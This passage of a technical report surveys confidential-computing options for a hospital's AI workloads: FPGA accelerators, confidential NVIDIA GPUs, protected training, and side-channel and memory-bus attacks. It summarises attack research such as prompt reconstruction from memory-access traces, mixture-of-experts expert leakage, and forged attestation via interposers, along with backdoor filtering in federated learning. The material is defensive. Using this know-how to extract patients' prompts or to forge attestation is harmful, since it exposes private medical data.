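| *SwiftKV* | Llama-2-7B | 4-bit | One U55C | 81.5 | 33.8 W |
| *SwiftKV* | ChatGLM-6B | 4-bit | One U55C | 96.3 | 33.8 W |
| EdgeLLM | Llama-2-7B | 4-bit | One VCU128 | 69.4 | 56.8 W |
| FlightLLM | Llama-2-7B | About 4-bit | One U280 | 55 | 45 W |

SwiftKV is the fastest, but the comparison is rough. Yang and colleagues' accelerator reads 6.73 GB per token, about twice as much as a 7-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights requires. Their power figure is for the whole card, while SwiftKV's is for the FPGA chip and its memory combined. Published speeds for EdgeLLM also differ. Yang and colleagues give 52.7 tokens a second on ChatGLM2-6B, while *SwiftKV* gives 85.8 on the closely related ChatGLM-6B.

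At 6.73 GB per token, the U55C's memory bandwidth would in theory allow 68 tokens a second, but Yang and colleagues reached 54% of that. Their accelerator uses about 93% of the bandwidth available to it while it reads weights. The rest of the loss comes mostly from other work, such as choosing the next token. *Hummingbird* (2025) comes closer to the limit on two small boards with slower memory, using 93–94% of their bandwidth. It runs an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 4.8 and 8.6 tokens a second.

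Other projects have tried smaller models. *LUT-LLM* (2025) replaces much of the arithmetic with stored tables and runs a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a V80. *ELiTeFormer* (2026) reports 5.6 times as many tokens per joule as an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Some of that gain comes from the model rather than the chip, because the FPGA ran a ternary model with about a billion parameters while the GPU ran a Llama 3 model at higher precision.

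Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same 4-bit weights on the FPGA and an NVIDIA A40, a 2020 GPU. With short texts, the GPU was 2.7 times as fast on average but used 1.75 times as much energy per token. At 16,000 tokens, the GPU was 4.2 times as fast, and the FPGA's energy advantage shrank to 18%.

That comparison covers only writing. Reading matters more for a hospital summarising long records, and the FPGA is at a greater disadvantage there. A GPU processes a whole prompt at once and loads each weight once, while Yang and colleagues' accelerator processes the prompt one token at a time. Even if the accelerator read twice as fast as it writes, it would take almost a minute to read a 4,000-token record before starting the summary.

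None of these accelerators encrypts its external memory or attests to what it is running, so their speeds are upper limits for a protected version. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) proposes protecting language models on small devices by putting a small block of FPGA logic inside a fixed AI chip. The fixed circuits would do most of the arithmetic, which they do better than an FPGA. The FPGA block would encrypt and check the weights, which is the part of the job most likely to change, and it could be updated when researchers found new attacks.

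### Changing the model

An FPGA can adapt to new kinds of model after it leaves the factory. The 4-bit format that Yang and colleagues used became a standard in 2023, two years after the U55C came out. A new bitstream configured circuits on the card to multiply numbers in that format directly, whereas the A40 must first convert them to 16 bits.

Changing a circuit is slow, however. Compiling a design for a large FPGA usually takes hours, because the tools have to place hundreds of thousands of components and route every wire. Sometimes they fail, and the designer has to change the circuit and try again. Loading the finished bitstream takes only seconds.

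Each new bitstream also needs a new signature and audit, so auditing could delay an urgent fix to the circuit more than compilation would.

A model may also need an operation that the circuit does not have. An ordinary accelerator can leave such operations to the host's processor, but here the host is untrusted and must not receive readable data. The software company would have to add the operation to the circuit or choose another model.

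An FPGA can also support an operation but run it slowly. GPT-OSS-20B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 201,088 entries, and in Yang and colleagues' simulations this step took 33% of the time per token, compared with 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. The A40 was 3.0 times as fast as the FPGA on GPT-OSS-20B and 2.1 times as fast on the Llama model.

The company can avoid most recompiling by building an overlay, a general neural network processor implemented on the FPGA. The company can then load a new model as weights and instructions without changing the bitstream. SkipOPU is an overlay for language models. Its extra control logic makes a clock speed above 225 MHz hard to reach, but this has little effect on performance when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.

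The alternative is to build a circuit for one particular model. *FlexLLM* (2026) is a library of parts for building such circuits, with separate designs for reading the prompt and writing the reply. Its test circuits run a Llama model with a billion parameters on a U280, and *FlexLLM* estimates the speed on a V80 by scaling up the U280 results.

| | Circuit for one model | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
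| To install a new model | Compile, audit and sign a new bitstream | Send new weights and instructions |
| What the bitstream's fingerprint identifies | The structure of the model | Only the processor |
| Who sets the order of operations | The circuit | Whoever supplies the instructions |
| Use of the chip | Can leave out everything the model does not need | Spends some logic on control |

As with GuardNN, a host that supplies an overlay's instructions could help the hospital extract the company's weights. The company could prevent this by signing each program and building its public key into the overlay, so that the overlay rejects any program the company hasn't signed. The attestation report should also cover the program and the weights.

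A dedicated circuit seems reasonable for the scan classifier, which may stay in use for years. Language models change too often for a dedicated circuit, so an overlay with signed programs would probably be better for summarizing the hospital's records.

### What cloud customers can rent

Amazon's current FPGA service is F2, the successor to F1. In November 2025, AWS announced that F2 was available in Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada (*Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available*, 2025). An F2 server has up to eight AMD VU47P FPGAs, each with 16 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CloudPrice, a site that compares cloud services, lists a total of 80 GiB of memory per FPGA.

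With that much memory, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would fit at 8 bits, but about 53 GB of them would have to be stored outside the HBM. If that slower memory matched the U250's 77 GB/s, the model would generate fewer than two tokens a second. An 8-billion-parameter model fits entirely in HBM. AWS puts the HBM's top speed at 460 gibibytes a second, which would limit the smaller model to about 60 tokens a second.

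The shell leaves 88% of the FPGA's resources to the customer. The version that AWS currently supports is 40% smaller because it has no built-in engine for moving data between the host and the card. Customers have to supply their own, which is more work for the software company but takes a circuit that handles the hospital's data out of the provider's control.

The documentation leaves the doubt about HBM unresolved. It describes customer circuits with direct access to the memory, but also an HBM monitoring interface between those circuits and the shell. Before leaving scans or records unencrypted in HBM, the hospital would need to know exactly what the shell can access.

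The main obstacle to keeping a design secret also remains on F2. The company's tools produce a design checkpoint, a file describing the finished circuit, and AWS's process combines it with the shell to make an image that the FPGA can load. This doesn't suit ShEF, which needs its own security kernel to decrypt the bitstream on the chip. The VU47P is also an UltraScale+ chip, so it has the permanent flaw that JustSTART exploits, and the hospital has to trust that Amazon set the right fuses.

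## Training and serving large models on confidential GPUs and other fixed chips

The largest language models need far more memory and bandwidth than an FPGA card offers, so companies mostly run them on GPUs. NVIDIA has built confidential computing into its data-centre GPUs since the H100, including the H200, B200 and Rubin. Customers can use it without rewriting their programs, but they have to trust much more hardware and software than with GuardNN.

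### How a confidential GPU works

A confidential GPU needs a confidential virtual machine, which runs the customer's programs, operating system and GPU driver. Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP isolates this virtual machine from the host. NVIDIA has published few details of how the GPU joins the virtual machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100, mainly by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip.

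1. The GPU starts several small security processors in turn. Each one's firmware must carry a valid NVIDIA signature.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret. They derive 44 keys from it, so that different kinds of traffic have different keys.
3. The GPU turns on a firewall that stops the host from reading its protected memory and most of its control registers.
4. The GPU signs a report with hashes of its firmware and settings. A program in the virtual machine checks the signature, asks NVIDIA's server whether any certificate is no longer valid, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values.
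5. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The hospital also has to check the virtual machine, because a genuine GPU could be attached to a virtual machine that leaks scans. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two checks together took about 1.2 seconds on a server with an H200. The verifier ran on the same server and skipped some checks it did not yet support, so a distant hospital should expect a longer wait.

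The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so scans and results pass between them encrypted, through a staging area in ordinary memory called the bounce buffer. Both sides count the messages on each channel, so the host can't replay an old one.

The scans and weights are unencrypted inside the H100's package. NVIDIA assumes, as Graviton does, that an attacker will not open the package to probe the memory. The RTX PRO 6000's memory is outside the package, and NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to it. It is less clear whether Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 encrypt memory inside the package. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that they do. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also describes data in the B200's memory as encrypted, but its detailed list of what is encrypted includes only the links and the command channel.

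When a model is too big for one GPU, data also travels over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. On the H100 and H200, NVIDIA offers a mode that puts eight GPUs and their four switches in one confidential virtual machine, but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. A technician who tapped those links could read the data. Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs.

### What the customer has to trust

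The trusted base includes the processor, the GPU, the driver and everything else in the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have found many flaws in both AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine gets the GPU's data as well.

They also found weak points in the connection to the GPU. The driver encrypts the contents of its management commands but not the pointers that track their place in the queue. A hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands, although the team did not show that this would expose a customer's data. When they scanned the control registers from the host in confidential mode, 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations returned non-zero values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do.

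The biggest unknown is CUDA, the NVIDIA software that runs programs on the company's GPUs and handles the customer's data and weights. CUDA's main driver is closed-source. Gu and colleagues could observe it using the encryption keys but could not establish whether it protects everything it should. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Their system, EnclaveX, releases decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and it disables the operating system's tools for copying memory. If the hospital's staff could log in to the virtual machine, the software company would need similar protection for its weights.

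### How much speed the protection costs

Published measurements range from almost no loss to more than a third of a GPU's throughput.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 on Azure | Llama 2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 on Google Cloud | Mistral 7B | 10 requests a second | 15% |
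| Wang and colleagues | The same | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | Batch of 1 | About 39% |
| Schambach and colleagues | The same | The same | Batch of 64 | About 26% |
| Confidential.ai | One B200, stock software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Confidential.ai | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
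| Confidential.ai | Four B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Confidential.ai | Eight B200s, tuned | The same | The same | About 3% |

Some of these figures are lower than the published ones because the studies calculate losses differently. If a GPU produces 100 tokens a second without protection and 80 with it, the loss is 20% of the original speed but 25% of the protected speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) uses the second method and reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1%. Schambach and colleagues, who report 62.8% and 35.0%, seem to use it too, because at a batch size of 64 their delay between tokens rose by 35.2%, which means about 26% fewer tokens a second.

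In Wang and colleagues' test with Mistral 7B, the average wait for the first token was 280 seconds without protection and 341 seconds with it. Requests were evidently arriving much faster than the GPU could handle them, so the result shows how much protection reduces capacity but is a poor guide to the delay on a lightly loaded server.

A second test kept a fixed number of requests in progress to measure how performance changes as a server fills up. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the protected GPU reached its limit of 0.84 requests a second at 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected one reached 1.01 at 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without. A hospital that planned its capacity from tests on a lightly loaded server could therefore face unexpectedly long waits at busy times. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare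 capacity.

Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, reports the lowest losses in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. It has an interest in showing that the technology is fast, as does NVIDIA, which puts confidential inference at up to 98% of normal speed. But Confidential.ai controlled its tests well, running each pair on the same server with the same disks and changing only the protection. It also published its poor results with stock software, which are in the same range as Schambach and colleagues' results on the H200.

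For a small model, the hospital may not need a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, also tested recent Intel processors with built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic. SGX or TDX reduced the throughput of Llama 2 7B on one processor by about 5–11%, and each token still took less than 200 milliseconds, roughly the time a person takes to read a word. With small batches, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the processor, but at a batch size of 128 they cost about the same.

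### The two main costs

Confidential.ai traced the slowdown on the B200 to overhead on each operation that the host processor sends to the GPU and on data that GPUs exchange. The arithmetic was hardly any slower.

In each step, the processor sends the GPU a series of small jobs to produce one token for every request in the batch. Encrypting the command channel increased the time to send a job from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test with the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, the serving software sent about 185 jobs per step, so protection added about 2.28 milliseconds to each step.

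At a batch size of 8, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The GPU produced 8 tokens in each step, so its output fell from about 1,770 tokens a second to 1,180, a loss of a third. If a batch of 64 took 15 milliseconds without protection, protection would still add 2.28 milliseconds, because the number of jobs stays the same, and the step would take 17.28. Output would fall from about 4,270 tokens a second to 3,700, a loss of 13%.

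The software can also combine many jobs into one recorded sequence, called a CUDA graph, and send them all at once. In a synthetic test with 181 jobs per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the jobs separately, but only 4% longer when one graph contained the whole step.

The stock software's biggest slowdown came from copying tokens from the GPU back to the processor, and larger batches did not reduce it. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the previous one is still being copied. In confidential mode the copy has to finish first, so the GPU sits idle. With Qwen3-8B, the performance loss was 34% at 16 simultaneous requests and 39% at 64. Moving the copying to a separate worker thread removed nearly all of this loss.

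The slowdown from encrypted NVLink is harder to fix in software. Encryption reduced bandwidth between GPUs by about 11–18%, and a small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Larger batches don't remove the slowdown, because more requests also mean more data to exchange. Using fewer GPUs helps. With four B200s instead of eight, MiniMax-M2.7 kept 94% of its throughput, and the loss from protection fell from about 3% to 1.5%.

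The loss also shrinks as replies get longer, because GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, it fell from 14.4% for 256-token replies to about 1% for 2,048-token replies, though these figures come from single runs and can be off by about two percentage points.

That is a problem for a hospital that wants short summaries of long records. In another test with 256-token replies, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts and 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. The software divided the model's attention calculations, which relate each token to the earlier ones, between GPUs. For Qwen3.5-397B, it kept each request's attention calculations on one GPU, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as the prompts got longer. The comparison is rough because the models and the number of GPUs differed, but the hospital should still ask how a provider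 divides its model between GPUs, since a model that fits on one GPU avoids the problem.

### Why training is harder to protect

Training involves more secrets than inference, and they keep changing. Besides the weights, the training software stores optimiser state, which records how each weight has been changing. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two extra numbers per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, these take up 64 GB at four bytes each.

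A confidential GPU can keep all this unencrypted inside its package, so it doesn't need version numbers like GuardNN's for its weights. But training runs can last for weeks, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its progress, in case something fails. The checkpoint has to be encrypted before it reaches the provider's disks, and the software needs a way to detect if the provider returns an old one.

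Training also creates constant traffic between chips. GPUs that work on different examples have to combine their gradients before updating the weights, and GPUs that share the layers of one model also exchange intermediate results. Confidential.ai measured the effect of this traffic on eight B200s.

| Model | Number format | Time without protection | Time with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
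| 41 billion parameters, dense | 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same | 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | Not specified | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Confidential.ai attributes the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs. These results are useful for fine-tuning a fairly large model on one server, but they don't show what would happen in a training run across hundreds of servers. In confidential mode, a network card can't exchange data directly with a B200's memory, so the data has to pass through the CPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 GB/s for this route on rented H100s, compared with 40 GB/s without protection. A large training run would probably lose much more than 13% under those conditions.

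Even perfect hardware would not stop the finished model from revealing what it learned. Someone who can query a language model can sometimes get it to repeat names, addresses or medical histories from its training data. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting each record's influence on the weights and adding random noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The hospitals would have to build it into the training program, since the chip cannot detect whether a model has memorised a patient's data.

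### Training for several data owners on Graphcore's chip

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes ITX, a design that could let several hospitals train a model together without showing one another their scans. Microsoft Research and the chip company Graphcore developed ITX for Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), which has 1,472 small cores and about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory.

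1. The hospitals agree on a training script. Each compiles it separately to confirm that they all get the same program.
2. Each hospital encrypts its scans with its own key.
3. A security unit on the IPU's board attests to the chip and the training job.
4. Each hospital checks the attestation, then releases its key.
5. The IPU decrypts the scans as they arrive, trains the model and encrypts the result.

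Unlike NVIDIA's design, ITX does not need a trusted processor in the host. The compiler schedules each core's work and all data movement in advance, so the host has little control over the training. Each job gets the whole IPU, so another customer cannot spy on it from inside the chip.

ITX encrypts checkpoints and gives each one a number, so the host can't alter a checkpoint or pass one off as another. But ITX has no secure record of which checkpoint is the latest, so the host could still restart training from an old one.

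The team built ITX into real chips, where it took up less than 1% of the area. They tested it by training three small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny images. Protection increased the training time of the largest, ResNet-110, by 3%, from 1,089 seconds to 1,123, and that of the smallest, ResNet-20, by 58%. Nearly all of the added time was spent loading keys into the encryption circuits, a step the team expected to speed up with better firmware. In confidential mode, the IPU trained these models 13 to 17 times as fast as a 48-core AMD virtual machine.

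ITX therefore works on a real chip, but the tests give little evidence about large models. ResNet-110 has fewer than two million weights, and the prototype used only one IPU. The prototype did not encrypt the links between IPUs or the link to the security unit, which carries the keys. It also could not yet resume securely from a checkpoint or check the hash of the training program after decrypting it.

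### Merging models on an FPGA

In federated learning, the scans never leave the hospitals. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends it to a central server, which merges the copies and returns the result. The server can still study a hospital's copy to learn about its patients, and a dishonest participant can submit a copy with a hidden backdoor, such as one that makes the model misclassify any scan with a certain mark. Looking for backdoors requires examining the copies, which the hospitals don't want the server to do.

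*FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) does both the checking and the merging inside a TEE on an FPGA board. The hospitals attest the TEE and then send it their encrypted models. The TEE merges them using an existing method called FLAME.

First, FLAME compares the direction of each hospital's change to the weights. With only two weights, changes of (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so their distance is 0. A change of (2, −1) is at right angles to both, so its distance from each is 1. FLAME discards models that are far from the majority. It then shrinks unusually large changes. If three remaining changes have lengths of 2, 4 and 8, the median is 4, so FLAME halves the longest. Finally, it averages the models and adds a little noise to weaken any remaining backdoor.

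FLAIRS merged 50 models trained on CIFAR-10 in 1.5 seconds, which includes transferring data to the FPGA but no other steps. FLAME took 766 seconds with secure multi-party computation and 2.6 seconds as ordinary software without privacy protection. The headline speed-up of more than 500 times therefore mostly reflects how slow the cryptography is. It is still impressive that the protected FPGA was faster than the unprotected software.

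FLAIRS shows that an FPGA can merge small models from dozens of participants, but not that it can train large ones, because the participants do all the training. Comparing every pair of models also takes much more computation as participants join, since 50 participants produce 1,225 pairs and 100 produce 4,950. Li and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope, and their design still relies on a protected processor to decrypt the models and control the FPGA.

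### Whole racks and running services

Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, slightly less than Kimi K3's weights need at 4 bits each. For models of this size, NVIDIA offers the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a single protected area, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. At 288 GB per GPU, the rack has almost 21 terabytes of GPU memory. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every internal link, and NVIDIA says it is in full production.

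NVIDIA also promises nearly the same speed with encryption as without it. A well-tuned service may achieve this, but the B200 results are not enough to confirm it, because dividing a model among more GPUs usually increases encrypted traffic. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips, so even this rack would have to exchange data with other racks over an ordinary network.

Customers can already rent smaller systems. The ETH Zurich team used a confidential H100 on Azure, and Wang and colleagues used one on Google Cloud. NEAR AI and Phala are among the companies that sell finished services, and Meta uses confidential computing for AI requests in WhatsApp. The November break-ins at NEAR AI and Phala happened through serving software and a developer mode, so a hospital choosing a service should ask for attestation that covers the virtual machine and the serving software as well as every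 GPU, and that shows debugging is off. The hospital should also ask who can log in.

### When an FPGA is still the better choice

An FPGA best suits a small model that rarely changes. Confidential GPUs lose the most speed on small jobs, because the fixed overhead of each command is large compared with the computation. A classifier built as a fixed circuit can run from start to finish without the host issuing a command for each layer.

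This could also help when an answer has to arrive within a strict time limit, though the advantage may be small. If a classifier needed 50 separate GPU commands, protection would add about 0.6 milliseconds per scan, too little for a doctor to notice. The delay might matter for a machine that has to react within a millisecond or two, but even then a CUDA graph could remove most of it.

The stronger argument for FPGAs is that an independent auditor can check their security circuits against the source code. Gu and colleagues could not do this for NVIDIA's GPUs, even after extensive reverse engineering. An FPGA design like GuardNN also doesn't require users to trust the server's processor or operating system. But the permanent circuits that load an FPGA's bitstream are also closed to auditors, and the Starbleed and JustSTART attacks targeted these circuits.

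The main argument against FPGAs is that confidential GPUs are easier to get and use. Confidential GPUs run existing software, hold much larger models and come with attestation from the chip maker. Amazon's F2 FPGA instances have no standard way to load an encrypted design, and a language model on an FPGA would have to share the chip with large encryption circuits.

For a hospital renting hardware in late 2026, a confidential GPU or processor is therefore the more practical choice, even for the scan classifier. The case for FPGAs is stronger inside the scanner. There, the software company's model would run on a machine the hospital owns, so the company would be the one with secrets to protect. The model would rarely change, and the company could install its keys before the scanner shipped.

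## Testing for physical attacks and side channels

Encrypted memory and a signed attestation do not limit what an observer can learn from the timing, size or power use of the hospital's work. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) notes that attestation proves which code and hardware are running but does not limit leaks through timing or traffic. The hospital, or an auditor working for it, has to test for those leaks separately. The right tests depend on what the attacker can reach, from the network to the chip.

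### Why a plain image classifier leaks little

Hua and colleagues rely on timing and memory addresses that don't vary with the data. An ordinary image classifier such as VGG16 meets that condition, but one that stops at an early layer once its confidence is high enough would not, because it would finish easy scans sooner.

The fixed pattern protects the scan but reveals the network's structure. Suppose someone watches the encrypted memory traffic of VGG16's first layer, with one byte per value. The accelerator reads 150,528 bytes of image and 1,728 bytes of weights, then writes 3,211,264 bytes of results. The input size matches a 224 by 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, with three colours per pixel. The observer has to guess that the layer keeps the image at its original size, but there are few plausible alternatives. Dividing the output by 50,176 then gives 64 filters, and dividing 1,728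 by 64 gives 27 weights per filter, which is a 3 by 3 window over three colours.

Hiding a network's structure from the host would take dummy reads and writes at every layer. This is unnecessary for a published network like VGG16, but a company with a secret structure should probably assume that the host will work it out.

Whether timing is fixed also depends on the chip. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues inferred what photographs showed just by timing the jobs that an image classifier ran on a GPU. Their remedy, which sends commands and data to the GPU on a schedule that does not depend on secrets, slowed the training of image classifiers by 10–22%. The hospital should therefore test the actual chip rather than rely on the general argument.

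### What an eavesdropper on the network can learn

An internet provider, or anyone else who can record the encrypted traffic between the hospital and the cloud, needs only an ordinary computer to analyze it. Traffic from a scan classifier reveals little beyond the number and size of the scans. Traffic from a language model reveals more, because most services stream the reply a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length or timing.

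In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded streamed replies from 28 commercial models. Using only packet sizes and timing, they trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They projected that, for 17 of the models, an eavesdropper could flag 5–20% of the target conversations without a false alarm, even with 10,000 other conversations for every target.

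The attack identifies a topic but does not recover the text. McDonald and Bar Or tested only one topic, but an eavesdropper could presumably train a classifier to detect another, such as a particular illness, in the same way. They also tested random padding, sending tokens in batches, and injecting dummy packets as defences. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

### What the host's software can learn

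The host can often tell which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses, even though it cannot read their contents. It needs no special equipment to do this.

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, a tool that runs on the host and traces memory accesses inside Intel TDX to within 64 bytes. They used it on the tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens before the model runs. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table, and every entry has its own address, so the sequence of addresses reveals the text. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals. A confidential GPU does not prevent this, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU.

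The standard defence is oblivious RAM, which shuffles the table and adds dummy accesses so that every lookup looks alike. Hornetz and colleagues consider the added time acceptable because the model itself takes most of the time. Lee and colleagues disagree, reporting that TDXRay's version made lookups take 53 to 369 times as long and that even a tuned version made users wait 3.1 times as long, on average, for the first token.

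OTRO avoids most of this delay by keeping several shuffled copies of the table and reshuffling used copies in the background. On a TDX machine with an H100, it added no noticeable wait for long prompts with most of the models tested. The host could still see the length of the prompt. Instead of using OTRO, the hospital could run the tokenizer on its own computers and send encrypted tokens.

For any given token, many of a language model's neurons output zero. Some serving programs save time by not reading those neurons' weights, but this makes them leak more. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked such a program inside TDX. Acting as the host, they monitored which weights the program read for only 100 neurons and recovered prompts and replies almost word for word. The attack slowed the model by only 3.7–7.2%, which a customer might easily miss. The attacker needs a copy of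 the base model, but many private services run public ones.

The remedy is to stop skipping computation. Jo and colleagues cite a model with 6.7 billion parameters for which skipping saves 32% of the computation, so running that model without skipping would take about 47% more computation.

Mixture-of-experts models have a similar weakness by design. In each of its 24 layers, GPT-OSS-20B sends a token to four of 32 experts, which are separate blocks of weights. Each layer has 35,960 possible combinations of experts, fewer than the 201,088 tokens in the model's vocabulary, but the choices in two layers could in principle distinguish every token.

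In practice the expert choices overlap, but they still reveal much of the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder that recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from a complete record of the model's expert choices. The result does not show how easily an attacker could get such a record.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, attempted that harder step on an ordinary AMD processor and an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They had 99.8% success in inferring patients' private details from prompts containing health records, and they reconstructed 92.8% of the replies. One of their GPU methods needed access to performance counters, which record how busy parts of the chip are. Neither chip was running in a confidential mode, so a hospital should ask its provider whether that mode turns the counters off.

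An FPGA could be less secure than a GPU for mixture-of-experts models. If the experts' weights are in external memory, the address of each read shows which expert the circuit is using, and encrypting the weights does not hide the address. The simplest defence is to choose a dense model.

### What a neighbouring customer can learn

A customer who merely rents part of a shared FPGA could use a voltage sensor to spy on neighbouring circuits. In *Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs*, Moini and colleagues (2021) used such a sensor to reconstruct handwritten digits that a small neural network on the same chip was classifying.

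Cloud providers prevent this by giving each customer a whole FPGA. Jin, Gohil and colleagues reported in *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) that Amazon did not let customers share an F1 chip. Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues found in *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) that commercial providers still avoided sharing for security reasons.

That policy does not protect the hospital from the provider, whose shell is on the same chip. A dishonest provider could build a voltage sensor into the shell, and ShEF's attestation report would not reveal it, because the report covers only the security kernel and the customer's bitstream.

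Zhao and colleagues suggest two countermeasures. Encrypting the bitstream makes it harder for an attacker to interpret the measurements, since current attacks need detailed knowledge of the circuit. ShEF can also surround the circuit with an "active fence" of extra logic that masks the circuit's power use with noise. An attacker can average out this noise by taking more measurements, about four times as many if the fence doubles the noise. A host that can run the same scan repeatedly can collect them, so the circuit should refuse to process a scan more than once.

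Customers sharing a GPU can also spy on each other. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack between isolated partitions of one GPU that estimated how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Renting the whole GPU would keep other customers out of the neighbouring partitions.

Even separate GPUs can leak information if they share the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, timed memory reads from one GPU while a language model ran on another. The delays tracked the length of the model's replies with a rank correlation of 0.99. For models that gave short refusals, the timings also revealed whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy.

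The full attack worked on only about two-thirds of fresh runs. It also requires a model that keeps moving data to the server's memory during a reply. A production system that moved data in short bursts did not leak measurably. Placing customers on separate memory controllers nearly removed the signal.

### What a probe on the memory bus can learn

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket.

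| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The prices come from Keysight (2025), KU Leuven, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), respectively. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

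WireTap and TEE.fail read memory traffic without changing it. They work because the processors' memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always has the same ciphertext. Once an attacker has matched a ciphertext to its value, they can recognize that value whenever it is written to that address again. Battering RAM instead uses an interposer that, according to The Hacker News (2025), redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory.

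TEE.fail also undermines attestation. Chuang and colleagues took an Intel machine whose official status was fully up to date and extracted the key used to authenticate its reports. With that key, they could sign a convincing TDX report for a computer with no protection.

They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so the customer's checks passed while the GPU work ran unprotected. The attestation was genuine and came from a GPU whose security was intact, but that GPU wasn't the one running the customer's work. This resembles a relayed attestation, except that the forged processor report removes the customer's main way of noticing the substitution. A hospital relying on these checks would have sent its scans to an unprotected machine.

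Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as an attack that takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel. Those conditions would stop most outsiders, but not a data centre's owner.

An FPGA with GuardNN's counters and tags should resist all three methods, because a table of known ciphertexts would soon go out of date and the chip would detect moved or replayed data. However, the published tests of GuardNN and ShEF measured speed and chip area, so an auditor would still need to try an interposer on the finished card.

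### What the chip itself gives away

Anyone who can put instruments next to the chip can measure its power use and electromagnetic radiation, which vary with the data even when the timing is fixed. Wei and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker could recover images of handwritten digits from the power use of an FPGA accelerator. *CSI NN* (Batina et al., 2019) used radiation from microcontrollers to recover both the structure and the weights of neural networks. Later studies attacked commercial AI hardware. *BarraCUDA* recovered weights from an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer with a built-in GPU, and *TPUXtract* recovered the layer settings of networks on Google's Edge TPU.

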